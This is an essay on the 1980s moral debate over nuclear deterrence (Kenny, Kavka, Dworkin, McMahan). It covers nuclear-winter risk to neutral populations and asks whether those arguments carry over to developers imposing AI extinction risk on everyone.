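# Nuclear deterrence as a moral precedent for exposing everyone to catastrophic risk, and what carries over to AI

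## The 1980s debate and what a moral precedent is

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on it through most of the Cold War. From about 1960, and most intensely in the 1980s, moral philosophers argued over whether deterrence wronged the people it endangered. They first considered civilians in the rival state, and later everyone else. Critics of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) now similarly charge that the companies and governments building it expose everyone on Earth to a chance of death for the sake of their own projects. Whether the older arguments support this charge depends on what, if anything, was wrong with deterrence.

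### How deterrence works

A state thinking of attacking another weighs what it would gain against what it would lose. The attack is worthwhile only if the gain, G, is greater than p × L, where p is the probability of retaliation and L is the loss from it. A defender can reduce G with fortifications or a strong army, or it can increase p × L. Nuclear deterrence relies on increasing p × L, because nobody has an effective defence against a full-scale nuclear attack. An essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review traces this reasoning to a school of thought that included the strategist Bernard Brodie and the diplomat George Kennan.

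Since L is enormous, p can be small, but it cannot be zero. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), Joseph Nye, a political scientist who ran nonproliferation policy in the Carter administration, describes what he calls the usability paradox: a threat deters only if there is some prospect of use, and the greater that prospect, the greater the danger that the weapons go off, by decision or by accident.

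The philosopher Jeff McMahan points out in *War and Peace* (1991) that a state cannot make war worse for an aggressor without making it worse for all parties. He reserves the word "war" for a conflict in which both sides strike, and concludes that deterrence may lower the chance of a one-sided nuclear attack but raises the chance of a large-scale nuclear war.

Retaliation is a credible threat only if the weapons survive the enemy's first strike, which is why nuclear states put missiles on submarines that are hard to find. When two rivals both have weapons that would survive, each can destroy the other no matter who starts. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. The term refers both to a policy of deliberately keeping the other side's population exposed and to a condition that two heavily armed states are in whatever their policies are. Nye notes that one can condemn the policy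 without being able to escape the condition. The distinction matters a great deal for a moral argument because people are responsible for policies, but it is much less clear who is responsible for a condition.

A state that means to retaliate must also choose what to hit. Countervalue targeting aims at cities, while counterforce targeting aims at missiles, airfields and other military assets. The choice matters to the just war tradition, a body of thought about when and how states may fight that began in Christian theology. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, states the two criteria most relevant here. Discrimination forbids the intentional killing of noncombatants, people who take no part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids force whose expected harm outweighs the good it is likely to achieve. A strike on a city plainly violates discrimination. A limited strike on a remote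 missile base might satisfy both criteria, and for a time this gave defenders of deterrence some hope of a morally acceptable version. But many military targets lie near cities, and McMahan argues that nearly every use strategists take seriously would either kill disproportionately at once or run a high risk of escalating until it did. Nye also worries that weapons small enough to spare civilians may come to look normal, and so more usable.

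### How the debate ran

The philosopher Douglas Lackey, in the notes to *Immoral Risks* (1985), dates the first wave of writing on nuclear deterrence to the 1950s, when the hydrogen bomb persuaded many doubters that nuclear weapons were different in kind from other weapons, and the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles announced a policy of "massive retaliation" in 1954.

The first sustained moral case against nuclear deterrence came from five Catholic university teachers, whose essays Stein (1961) collected in *Nuclear Weapons and Christian Conscience*. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in *War and Murder* (1961) that war may sometimes be just but the deliberate killing of harmless noncombatants never is. Robert Markus built on this premise, arguing that nuclear warfare necessarily kills noncombatants indiscriminately and that keeping the hydrogen bomb as a deterrent means intending, in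 certain circumstances, to use it that way. He concluded that the policy contains a murderous intention even if nobody ever acts on it. Anthony Kenny reviewed the essays in *Catholics against the Bomb* (1961) and mostly agreed with them.

Stein had separately charged that the mere willingness to risk a war that could poison the whole planet was "a wickedness without parallel". Kenny saw a difficulty in condemning an action for its risk and not for its own sake, because the prohibition is then no longer absolute and we have to calculate probabilities and compare dangers. For example, driving that would be criminal in someone out for pleasure may be admirable in an ambulance driver. The charge about risk and the most natural answer to it were both in print about twenty years before they became central to the debate.

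In between, the argument was mostly about threats. Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) objected that deterrence rests on immoral threats. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) challenged the moral link between threat and act by arguing that it can be right to form an intention that would be wrong to carry out.

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, Ronald Reagan's presidency brought what some called a new Cold War, and millions of people marched for a freeze on nuclear arsenals. In 1982 Lackey published "Missiles and Morals", which condemned deterrence on utilitarian grounds by comparing expected deaths. On 3 May 1983 the National Conference of Catholic Bishops in the United States adopted a pastoral letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, by 238 votes to 9. The bishops described the arms race as an unprecedented threat to human life and civilization. They rejected any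 intention to kill the innocent as part of deterrence but gave deterrence itself a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". McMahan and others found these positions hard to reconcile. That December, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the nuclear winter hypothesis in *Science*, which held that a nuclear war might darken and cool the planet and so kill people far from any target.

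The academic debate peaked in 1985. In April the journal *Ethics* published a special issue on deterrence, which included McMahan's article and Gerald Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985). In the autumn *Social Philosophy and Policy* published *Nuclear Rights/Nuclear Wrongs* (1985), in which Eric Mack wrote about the killing of innocent bystanders in war and Lackey argued against deterrence again, this time without relying on utilitarianism. McMahan (1986) then wrote about the interests of future generations.

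### From threats to risks

Philosophers who had spent two decades on threats turned to risks partly because the argument from threats worked only if leaders actually intended to retaliate in an immoral way. Defenders of deterrence could reply that the threat was a bluff, that the leaders had not made up their minds, or that the missiles were aimed at military targets. American officials gave the bishops a version of the last reply. These replies are much weaker against an objection based on risk. People who live beside a missile base face the same danger whether or not anyone is aiming at them, and a president's private decision to bluff protects them only if nobody else can release the weapons.

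McMahan also objected to some writers' claim that the deterrent intention is wrong because it corrupts the people who hold it. He argued that this treats the offenders as the victims, when the primary victims of deterrence are those who would die if it failed. He wanted to keep the claim that a nuclear attack on civilians would be wrong and add a different principle to it: other things being equal, it is wrong to risk doing what it would be wrong to do, and wrong to support a policy that carries such a risk.

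The prospect of nuclear winter enlarged the group of possible victims. Dworkin observes that fallout or a nuclear winter would harm citizens of other countries, who are noncombatants even if a defender of deterrence holds every citizen of an aggressor state partly responsible for its aggression. Many of them live in neutral states, which neither have nuclear weapons nor belong to an alliance with a state that does. Because nobody threatens them and their deaths would serve no strategic purpose, they cannot object on their own behalf to being immorally threatened, but they can object to being put at risk.

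By 1991 McMahan was making their case directly. West European governments wanted any Soviet attack to carry a high probability of escalating to global nuclear war, because this would deter the Soviets best. This put the entire world at risk for the sake of West European security. McMahan concedes that nobody intends the risk to outsiders, but he still calls its creation "profoundly unjust". He argues that most of his readers would think it monstrous if Israel and its Arab neighbours built major nuclear arsenals and endangered people everywhere over a regional conflict, however much the conflict mattered to them. If that indignation is justified, then the people whom the existing nuclear powers endanger are entitled to feel it too. The argument appeals to consistency, so it gives readers who feel no indignation about the regional arsenals no reason to change their minds.

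### The moral vocabulary

Most of these writers were nonconsequentialists, or were at least trying out nonconsequentialist arguments. Nonconsequentialists hold that the rightness of an act does not depend only on how good its outcome is. On such a view, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Dworkin lists several things that might make an act wrong on such views, including that it violates somebody's rights or that the agent cannot justify it to the people it harms.

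Contractualism, which T. M. Scanlon later developed into a full theory, is based on the idea of justification to each person. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allows it. For example, pedestrians could reasonably reject a principle that let late drivers ignore red lights. Ex ante contractualism judges a principle by each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. It would allow a vaccine that will kill one unidentified child in a million and save many more, because the vaccine improves every child's prospects.

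In this literature, a complaint is an objection that an individual can raise on their own behalf. For example, a woman who lives downwind of a leaking chemical plant has a complaint about the danger to her. On the strictest versions of contractualism, complaints cannot be added together. If ten thousand of her neighbours face the same danger, there are ten thousand more complaints, each only as strong as hers. This is awkward for anyone who thinks extinction is so terrible because of the number of people who could die.

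The doctrine of double effect holds that causing harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when intending the same harm, as an end or a means, would not be. The usual example contrasts a pilot who bombs a munitions factory, knowing that some people nearby will die, with a pilot who bombs the same people to frighten their government. McMahan reports one test for distinguishing intended harm from merely foreseen harm, which is to ask whether the pilot would have succeeded just as well if, by a miracle, no civilians had been there. The first pilot would have, but the second would have failed. McMahan warns that philosophers have no generally accepted test.

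Finally, risk imposition is acting so that another person faces a chance of harm they would not otherwise face. A drunk driver who gets home without touching anyone has imposed a risk on everybody he passed. Risk and intention usually occur together, but Dworkin imagined a case that separates them, in which a shield sends incoming missiles back to their launch sites, including those near cities. A state that installs the shield may impose as much risk on enemy civilians as a deterrent would, without ever intending to retaliate.

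### Arguing from a precedent

A moral precedent is not like a legal one. No court ruled on deterrence, and later generations have no duty to follow what philosophers wrote in 1985. The old case matters because the reasons in it may apply again. The argument has this form:

1. Policy D was wrong because of features F.
2. Policy A has features F.
3. So policy A is wrong for the same reason.

Here D is nuclear deterrence and A is the development of AI that may cause human extinction. The argument fails if D was not wrong, which remains possible because the debate of the 1980s ended without agreement. Dworkin sorts the positions by whether they permit using nuclear weapons and whether they permit threatening to use them. David Gauthier permitted both, Kavka thought the threat could be legitimate although use was wrong, and Dworkin himself rejected both. In *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), Kenny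 divides the defenders of deterrence who renounced full-scale nuclear war into those who thought some smaller uses might be legitimate and those who defended possession while agreeing that every use would be wrong. Nye still defends deterrence, on conditions that include minimizing harm to innocent people and relying less on the weapons over time.

It can also fail because F was not the reason. Suppose deterrence was wrong because it involved an intention to kill civilians. Then the danger to neutral nations was a regrettable side effect, and the precedent has no bearing on a project that creates the same danger without that intention. If McMahan is right that the risk was the real objection, much more may carry over. A good deal of what carries over to AI therefore depends on the choice of F.

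The precedent can also fail because A lacks F. AI development might not endanger everyone, or might do so in a way that differs in some respect that mattered in the nuclear case. This is harder to judge because many of the features come in degrees. For example, a risk can be one in ten or one in a billion.

Few defenders of the argument now treat the wrongness of deterrence as absolute. McMahan describes a strong moral presumption against deterrence, which sufficiently bad consequences of disarming could override. Even if the argument carries over to AI, then, it establishes at most a presumption against AI development, and whether anything overrides that presumption is a separate question. If the precedent fails, AI development could still be wrong for reasons that have no parallel in the nuclear case.

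### The claim about AI, and a different use of the comparison

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI systems cause the death of all humans. The best-known statement about it is a single sentence published in May 2023, which ranked the risk with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The hundreds of people who signed it included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and the chief executives of three frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models of their time), OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Those executives have in effect granted that the risk deserves the world's attention, so an argument with them that uses the nuclear precedent can take that as given.

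Others reject the claim, including Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and has disputed it publicly for years. Anyone who agrees with him will say that A lacks F and reject the argument at that point. *Today's AI Threat*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, makes a more limited objection. It accepts that AI needs urgent policy responses but argues that the comparison with sudden nuclear attack is misleading. It proposes nuclear winter as the better model because the disruption spreads through global systems in uncertain and complex ways. This objection challenges one account of how AI might do harm, but it does little to weaken the moral precedent, because the prospect of nuclear winter is what brought neutral nations into the argument about deterrence.

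AI policy writers also compare AI with nuclear weapons for another purpose. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a standoff in which each state holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after mutual assured destruction. They adapt deterrence as a way for states to restrain one another's AI projects, whereas the argument from precedent treats it as a past policy whose wrongness, if it was wrong, counts against the projects themselves. Someone who believes that deterrence kept the peace at a tolerable risk might welcome the standoff and deny that there is a precedent to apply, while someone who believes that it wronged neutral nations has reason to ask how the standoff would affect them.

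## Establish who is exposed and how large each person's risk is

An objection to deterrence on behalf of the people it endangered must first establish who they were and how likely each of them was to die. This is easier to do for particular people, so here are three examples. The first is a civilian in Leningrad in 1985. She lives among the shipyards of the Soviet Union's second city, which American missiles would very probably hit in a full-scale war. The second is a farmer in Nigeria in 1985, whose country is neutral and whose village nobody has any reason to attack. The third is a farmer in Nigeria in 2026. She has no connection with any frontier developer, but she would die with everyone else if AI caused human extinction.

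### Most people lived outside the nuclear states

Lackey counted five states that practised deterrence in 1985: China with a billion people, the Soviet Union with 272 million, the United States with 234 million, the United Kingdom with 56 million and France with 54 million. He put their combined population at 1.617 billion, or 33% of the world's 4.889 billion people. He left out India, which had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but had no means of delivering one. So about 3.27 billion people, two thirds of humanity, lived outside the five states.

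Several hundred million of the 3.27 billion were not neutral, because they lived in countries such as West Germany, Japan and Poland, whose governments were allied to a superpower. But China accounts for most of Lackey's 33%, and the other four nuclear states together had only about 13% of the world's people. India and Pakistan have since built arsenals, so a similar count today would put nearly half of humanity inside nuclear states, though Nigeria would still be outside the count.

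### How a distant war reaches a neutral country

The Nigerian farmer could die in a nuclear war even if no bomb fell on Africa. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress commissioned, describes how this could happen. The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires in the wreckage. If there is enough to burn, these fires can merge into a firestorm, whose column of hot air carries soot upwards.

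The effects depend mostly on how high the soot rises. Rain and settling remove it from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere has no rain and very little vertical mixing, so soot there can stay up for years while winds carry it around the world. Sunlight also heats the dark particles and lifts them higher, as happened to the smoke from the Australian forest fires of 2019 and 2020. With less light reaching the ground, the land cools quickly and rainfall declines, so crops ripen late or die of cold.

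People can also go hungry in a country with a tolerable harvest, because governments that normally export food are likely to keep it for their own people. Participants at the *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), held by Pugwash, a scientists' organisation that works on nuclear risks, made the same point about medicines and fuel, which depend on long international supply chains. Farmers who grow their own food have some protection against a collapse in trade, though less if they buy fertiliser or seed from abroad.

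The cooling would be worst at high northern latitudes. Some models described at the workshop project near-total failure of staple crops in the Nordic countries for up to five years. Leningrad is about as far north as Oslo, so if the civilian there survived the attack, she would face some of the worst of the famine. The farmer lives in the tropics and would probably see less cooling, so his chance of dying is different from hers and much harder to estimate.

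### What the models show and what scientists dispute

In their 1983 paper, Turco, Sagan and their colleagues calculated that a war of several thousand megatons could cut daylight to a few per cent of normal and lower land temperatures to between −15 and −25°C. (A megaton is the explosive force of a million tonnes of TNT.) Their model was one-dimensional and left out much of the warming effect of the oceans. By 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, using a three-dimensional model, thought the result would be milder, closer to a "nuclear autumn".

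In later models, which include the oceans, the cold lasts for about a decade and is worst in the first few years. Modelling from 2022 also estimated how the soot would affect the amount of food each country had left. Three of its scenarios illustrate the range.

| Soot in the stratosphere | Assumed war | Killed directly | Without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 100 weapons the size of the Hiroshima bomb | 27 million | 255 million |
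| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan, 500 weapons about seven times as large | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | Attacks on the United States, Russia, China and four other countries, 4,400 weapons of the larger size | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In each case hunger would kill many more people than the explosions. The modellers used 2010 populations, which total about 6.7 billion for the countries they covered. About 2.1 billion of those people lived in the seven countries attacked in the largest war. Even if everyone in those seven countries starved, more than 3 billion of the dead would be elsewhere, about 70% of everyone outside the seven. If these figures are anywhere near right, most victims of a superpower war would be third parties.

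These figures may be wrong, because the modellers assumed that all international trade in food stops and that people eat half of the grain that now goes to livestock. In the 47-million-tonne case, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. Nobody expects equal sharing after a nuclear war, but under the same climate, what people do makes the difference between 2.5 billion deaths and none. Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, a submission to a United Nations panel, argues that the longer-term toll depends crucially on how food systems adapt, and calls for field trials of crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions.

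*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that scientists also remain divided over the climate effects. The National Academies committee did no modelling and did not tie any particular war to a particular outcome, so its study neither confirms nor refutes the famine figures. It does list the assumptions they depend on. Modern cities may burn quite differently from those that burned in the 1940s, and nobody has good data on how much fuel they contain. Existing models are poor at predicting how high the smoke would rise, and how much of it rain would wash out on the way up is a major unknown. The uncertainty grows with each step. Congress also excluded radioactive fallout from the study, although fallout could also harm people in neutral countries.

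The committee also criticizes the size of the wars in earlier studies. Many assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles, and some assumed that a state would fire its whole arsenal, when it would more likely fire about half. The committee's own largest baseline scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half as many as the 150-million-tonne case.

This criticism is much weaker for 1985. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986 and just over 12,000 at the start of 2026, according to *Arsenal nuclear mundial podría crecer por primera vez* (2026), a report of a UN meeting in the Mexican newspaper El Heraldo de Saltillo. For the farmer of 1985, a war with many thousands of explosions was a real possibility. Arsenals are smaller in 2026, though the same report expects them to grow again. The doubts about fire and smoke apply to both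 dates.

A better assessment may come in 2027, when a panel of 21 scientists is due to report to the UN General Assembly on the physical and social effects of nuclear war (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*). The UN last attempted a study of this kind in 1988.

### People not yet born

Rendall argues in *Nuclear Deterrence* (2021) that most of the damage from a major nuclear war would fall on third parties, and that future generations would be the largest group of victims. He gave the reasoning in *Nuclear Weapons and Intergenerational Exploitation* (2007). If deterrence works as well as its defenders believe, it protects each generation that lives before it fails. But if states rely on it for centuries, it will eventually fail, and the people who live afterwards will suffer the consequences for a very long time without having benefited much. There could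 be a great many of them. Rendall cites an estimate by Sagan and Turco that about a quadrillion people will have lived if humanity lasts ten million years, as a successful species typically does.

These people may not all be potential victims, however, because if nobody survived a nuclear war, there would be no descendants to suffer. Rendall is mostly concerned with the descendants of survivors, who would live in a damaged world. McMahan's *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* addresses the harder case of extinction, although he notes that most scientists thought a nuclear war unlikely to cause it.

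McMahan concedes that preventing people from ever existing is not against their interests, so on his view they are not victims in the ordinary sense. He still thinks it is of the utmost importance that there should be future generations. His main argument starts from the claim, which almost everybody accepts, that it would be wrong to create a person whose life would be nothing but misery. He thinks the best explanation is that being created would be bad for that person. But if a person can be harmed by being created with a terrible life, a person can also benefit from being created with a good one. Since we have some moral reason to benefit people, we have some reason to make sure that people with good lives exist.

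The natural objection is that if a happy person is never born, nobody goes without the benefit. This objection relies on what McMahan calls the Complainant Requirement, the principle that an act cannot be wrong unless it is bad, or worse, for someone. He rejects the principle because of an example from Derek Parfit. Suppose a society adopts a policy that makes everyone now alive slightly better off but lowers the quality of life for centuries afterwards. The policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually nobody is alive who would have existed without it. These later people have lives worth living, so the policy was not worse for any of them. The Complainant Requirement therefore permits the policy, which McMahan thinks is plainly wrong.

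He sees that his argument alone would imply that declining to settle a second planet might be as bad as extinction, since it might prevent as many good lives. Hardly anyone believes this. He replies that extinction would also end the development of human culture and take away much of the point of what living people are doing. This reply seems reasonable, but part of it is about the interests of the living, who already had an objection.

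The example shows that an act can be wrong without being worse for anyone. But it does not give the unborn a complaint of their own, which is a problem for anyone who wants to count them within a contractualist theory. The same problem arises for the descendants of survivors, most of whom would owe their existence to the war. Rendall answers that denying they are harmed conflicts with our basic moral intuitions, since the same reasoning implies that squandering resources harms nobody in the far future. He adds that life after a nuclear war might be so wretched that its victims could complain of having been born at all.

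Human extinction caused by AI would leave no later generations to live in the ruins, so the people Rendall is most concerned about would not exist. Extinction could be far worse than a nuclear war with survivors, yet leave fewer people with a complaint. Anyone who holds that AI development endangers future generations therefore needs something like McMahan's argument, and cannot simply add up future victims.

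### Working out one person's risk

For people already alive there is a simple formula:

*a person's risk = the chance of the catastrophe × the chance that this person dies in it*

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a major nuclear war is 0.5% every year, regardless of what happened in earlier years. The chance of getting through 40 years without a war is then 0.995^40, or about 81.8%, so the chance of at least one war is about 18.2%. If the Leningrad civilian has a 90% chance of dying in such a war, her risk over the period is 16.4%. If the Nigerian farmer has a 40% chance of dying in it, his risk is 7.3%.

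The 40% is a guess within a very wide range. In comparing deterrence with driving, Lackey supposed that a nuclear winter would kill 200 million people outside the United States, about 4% of the people who lived there. Using 4% instead of 40% lowers the farmer's risk to 0.7%, and using the 70% that the largest modelled famine implies raises it to 12.7%. The yearly chance of war matters as much. If we keep the 40% and change the yearly chance from 0.5% to 0.1%, his risk is 1.6%. With a yearly chance of 1%, it is 13.2%.

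If AI causes human extinction, each person's chance of dying is 1, so the 2026 farmer's risk equals the chance of extinction. Her distance from the laboratories and her store of food make no difference. If the chance of extinction over her remaining life is 3%, her risk is also 3%, compared with an illustrative 7.3% for the farmer in 1985. This leaves out AI disasters that some people would survive, which would add to her risk.

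These figures are for a person's total risk from a catastrophe, but a policy imposes only the risk that the person would not otherwise have faced. If the 1985 farmer would have had a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war without deterrence, then deterrence added 6.3 percentage points to his risk, not 7.3. If his chance without deterrence would have been higher than 7.3%, deterrence made him safer. The same subtraction is needed for AI, and in both cases people disagree about what would have happened without the policy.

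### What forecasters say

Published estimates of the chance of nuclear war differ widely. Rendall thinks 1% a year is not outlandish for the Cold War, and at that rate the chance of a war passes 50% after 69 years. He reports that President Kennedy put the danger during the Cuban missile crisis alone at between one in three and one in two. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz held that the probability of major war among nuclear states approaches zero.

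The total risk of nuclear war depends heavily on whether the yearly risk declines. The physicist Richard Garwin pointed out that if the yearly risk starts at 1% and falls by a fifth every year, the total for all time stays below 5%, because 1% + 0.8% + 0.64% and so on never adds up to more than that. Rendall considers that steady a decline very optimistic. Several decades without a nuclear war don't settle the question, because they are about what we would expect whether the risk over that time was 15% or 40%.

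In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that asked about the dangers of both nuclear weapons and AI. The median specialist gave an 8% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record in earlier contests, gave 4%. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median specialist gave 3% and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A larger 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median of 5%, but its question also covered permanent and severe disempowerment, which people might survive. Some well-known researchers put the chance of extinction above 50%, while others think it is negligible.

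If we again suppose that a Nigerian farmer has a 40% chance of dying in the nuclear catastrophe, the specialists' median forecasts give her a 3.2% risk of dying from nuclear weapons and a 3% risk from AI. The superforecasters' medians give 1.6% and 0.38%. The groups differ by a factor of two about nuclear war and a factor of eight about AI. The farmer's two risks are therefore about equal on the specialists' forecasts, while the nuclear risk is several times larger on the superforecasters'. These forecasts cover nearly eighty years, about twice the period in the worked example. The tournament also ended before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants had seen only much weaker AI systems than today's.

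### The people who run the policy

The people who made and carried out nuclear policy were in danger themselves. Command posts and missile crews were obvious targets, although governments built deep shelters for some leaders. No shelter would protect a frontier AI developer's executives and engineers, or the officials who regulate them, from human extinction, so their risk of dying that way is the same as anyone else's.

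| Who | Under nuclear deterrence | Under AI development that may cause extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People who run the policy | Often targets, though some leaders have shelters | Executives, staff and officials all die if extinction happens |
| Other people in the states that run it | Live in or near targets, and face famine if they survive | All die |
| Civilians in a rival state, such as the Leningrad civilian | Live in or near targets, and face famine if they survive | All die |
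| People in allied states | Many live near bases or other targets | All die |
| People in neutral states, such as the Nigerian farmers | Face cooling, hunger and the loss of trade, with a chance of dying that scientists dispute | All die |
| Future generations | Live in a damaged world if some people survive the war | Never exist |

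## Check whether harm is intended

Of the three people, only the Leningrad civilian lived in a place that somebody had aimed a missile at. Many philosophers of the 1980s thought deterrence was wrong because of this targeting. If they were right, deterrence is a poor precedent for AI, because frontier developers neither threaten anybody with extinction nor want it.

### The Deontologist's Argument

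Deontologists are nonconsequentialists who hold that some kinds of act are wrong in themselves. McMahan gave the name "Deontologist's Argument" to the most familiar moral objection to deterrence, which he set out in order to reject it:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a state must threaten if it wants to deter.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
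3. A credible policy of deterrence requires a conditional intention to use the weapons.
4. So deterrence is wrong, even if it succeeds and nobody ever fires a missile.

A conditional intention is an intention to do something if a stated condition comes about. In this case, the condition is an attack.

Kenny defends something close to this argument. He starts with what he considers the best defence of deterrence, that a state could threaten a limited strike on armies, transport and command posts, which would cripple an aggressor but leave most of its people alive. He doubts that such a strike is possible. In 1981 the British government simulated a Soviet attack in which no bombs fell on inner London and only five hit targets around its edge. It estimated that five million people in the London area would die within two months. Kenny expects that a "limited" attack on the Warsaw Pact would kill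 tens of millions. Even if planners could keep casualties to an acceptable level, he thinks carrying out the strike would be reckless folly, because the enemy could respond with an all-out attack.

He then argues that adding a condition does not make a wrongful intention innocent. A judge may intend to imprison a man if a jury convicts him, but not regardless of the verdict. The conditional intention is acceptable only because it is legitimate to imprison a convicted man. If an act is wrong in all circumstances, it is also wrong to intend to do it in some of them.

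In 1983 the journalist Clifford Longley published a counterargument, which he attributed to the priest Gerard Hughes. If I have a duty to prevent some terrible situation, and can be sure of preventing it only by intending to do something immoral if it arises, is my intention still immoral? Bishop B. C. Butler replied that nobody can intend to respond to a situation he is certain will never arise. Kenny calls this decisive. Butler's reply does show that anyone with a deterrent intention must accept some chance of acting on it, but not that a small chance is never worth accepting.

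Kenny concedes, more readily than most critics, that a president could deter an enemy without having decided to retaliate, so long as he had not ruled it out. Much of the fear comes from the mere existence of the weapons, an effect that McGeorge Bundy, a former American national security adviser, called existential deterrence. But a nation has the power to retaliate only if the people in its chain of command are willing to do so. Kenny finds it horrible that the policy makes readiness to commit mass murder on command the mark of a good serviceman. He thinks this willingness is as wrong as an outright intention, because calling an act absolutely wrong means saying it is not an option.

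Kenny tests defenders of deterrence by asking what they would do if it failed. If a friend answers that the only thing to do would be to surrender, Kenny thinks they agree on the fundamentals and can go on to discuss risk and expense. If the friend would retaliate, Kenny calls him "a man with murder in his heart".

A defender of deterrence might reply that a state of mind matters little if it keeps the peace. Kenny answers that the British cabinet had time to change its mind in the Second World War, whereas a president would have to choose a response within the thirty-minute flight of an intercontinental missile. People are therefore likely to do in a war what they resolved to do in peacetime. This is a good reason to care about intentions, but it depends on what they may cause. Someone persuaded by it could object to the danger directly, without appealing to intentions.

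### Why aiming might matter when the risk is the same

Dworkin tries to explain why intention matters even when it makes no difference to the danger. He compares two imaginary devices, each of which works half the time. The autoretaliator, which he takes from Kavka, redirects incoming missiles to targets its owner chose in advance, in this case Soviet cities. His own bounce-back shield returns missiles to their launch sites, and may put civilians in equal danger if many of those sites are near cities.

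Suppose the Soviet government moves its launchers into empty countryside. The owner of the shield has no reason to object. But if the Soviet government disperses the population of its cities, the owner of the autoretaliator must find a way to threaten people in their new homes, because his plan works only if civilians remain in danger. Ordinary deterrence likewise requires a state to try to overcome any defence that would protect the other side's civilians. Dworkin concludes that a state may install the shield but not the autoretaliator.

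He makes a similar point about traffic. Pedestrians may have good reason to accept the danger from cars, since they also benefit from driving. But they would not accept an institution that deliberately killed just as many people, as in Aztec sacrifice. This suggests that we care about more than the number of deaths, though some of the reaction may be horror at the killers.

Dworkin allows that a threat can sometimes make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong. For example, a state might announce that drunk drivers will pay into a fund for accident victims, including people they never hit. The drivers cannot fairly complain, because they had a warning, could have avoided the fine and had no right to drive drunk. The Leningrad civilian, by contrast, may know about the American threat but cannot stop her government from attacking.

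### Kavka's reply

Kavka rejects what he calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, the claim that it is always wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. He begins by explaining why nearly everyone accepts it. If a man is about to commit a murder but his victim dies of a heart attack first, we think he is as bad as a murderer. If he changes his mind, we think he has corrected a fault. We also tend to treat an intention as the beginning of the act. Conditional intentions seem no different. If I resolve to kill my neighbour the next time he insults me, I am still at fault even if he never insults me again.

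Kavka then describes what he calls a special deterrent situation. An agent is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes four things:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if it happens.
2. This intention would very probably prevent the offence.
3. The harm he threatens is very large, but roughly equal to the harm of the offence or smaller.
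4. If the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

Kavka imagines a nation that expects to be attacked by its rival unless it sincerely intends to retaliate. The nation cannot safely bluff, because spies or leaks would probably expose the bluff. It also knows that retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, including people in other countries, and would do no good that could justify this. Kavka assumes, with some restrictions, that when the stakes are this high one should do what has the best expected results. He concludes that the nation should form the intention to retaliate, although it would be wrong to act on it. This is the first of his three paradoxes, and it contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle.

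He thinks the principle fails here because it judges an intention only by the act intended. This is usually reasonable, since most intentions matter only through the acts they lead to. But an intention can also have what he calls autonomous effects, which occur whether or not anybody carries it out. A deterrent intention is valuable because it changes what an enemy does, and if it succeeds, there is no occasion to retaliate. The person who forms the intention may have no desire to retaliate.

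His other two paradoxes are about the person who has to form the intention. A rational agent's intentions follow from his view of the reasons for acting. If he is also good, and sees conclusive reasons not to retaliate, he cannot sincerely intend to retaliate just by vowing to. So there are right actions that only a worse or less rational person can perform. It follows that a good person might have a duty to corrupt himself, perhaps through a re-education programme that would make him vengeful. Kavka imagines one person who refuses to try, one who succeeds and one who sincerely tries but fails, and observes that we are inclined to admire the one who fails.

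These paradoxes are puzzles only for people who care about both consequences and character. *The Moral Status of Nuclear Deterrent Threats* (1985) points out that a strict utilitarian should regard the Wrongful Intentions Principle as plainly false, because an intention with good effects is a good one to have. Kavka grants that an extreme Kantian, who thinks only character and will matter morally, can reject all three paradoxes without qualm. He also expects special deterrent situations to be rare, since bluffing usually has a good chance of working. He says only that the nuclear standoff may be one, if strategists are right that the intention has to be real.

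### Gauthier and Lewis

Gauthier thought there was no paradox, because if it is rational to form a deterrent intention, it is also rational to carry it out. He saw retaliation as part of the policy and thought we should assess the two together. This has some appeal, because a small country that is truly resolved to fight to the death may never have to, and it seems odd to praise the resolve but call the fighting a mistake.

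The philosopher David Lewis disagrees in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984). He argues that forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are separate acts, so we can consistently approve of one and condemn the other. By the same reasoning, Lewis thinks a missile officer who protects his country by becoming ready to massacre is both a benefactor and a fiend, and we don't need a single verdict on him.

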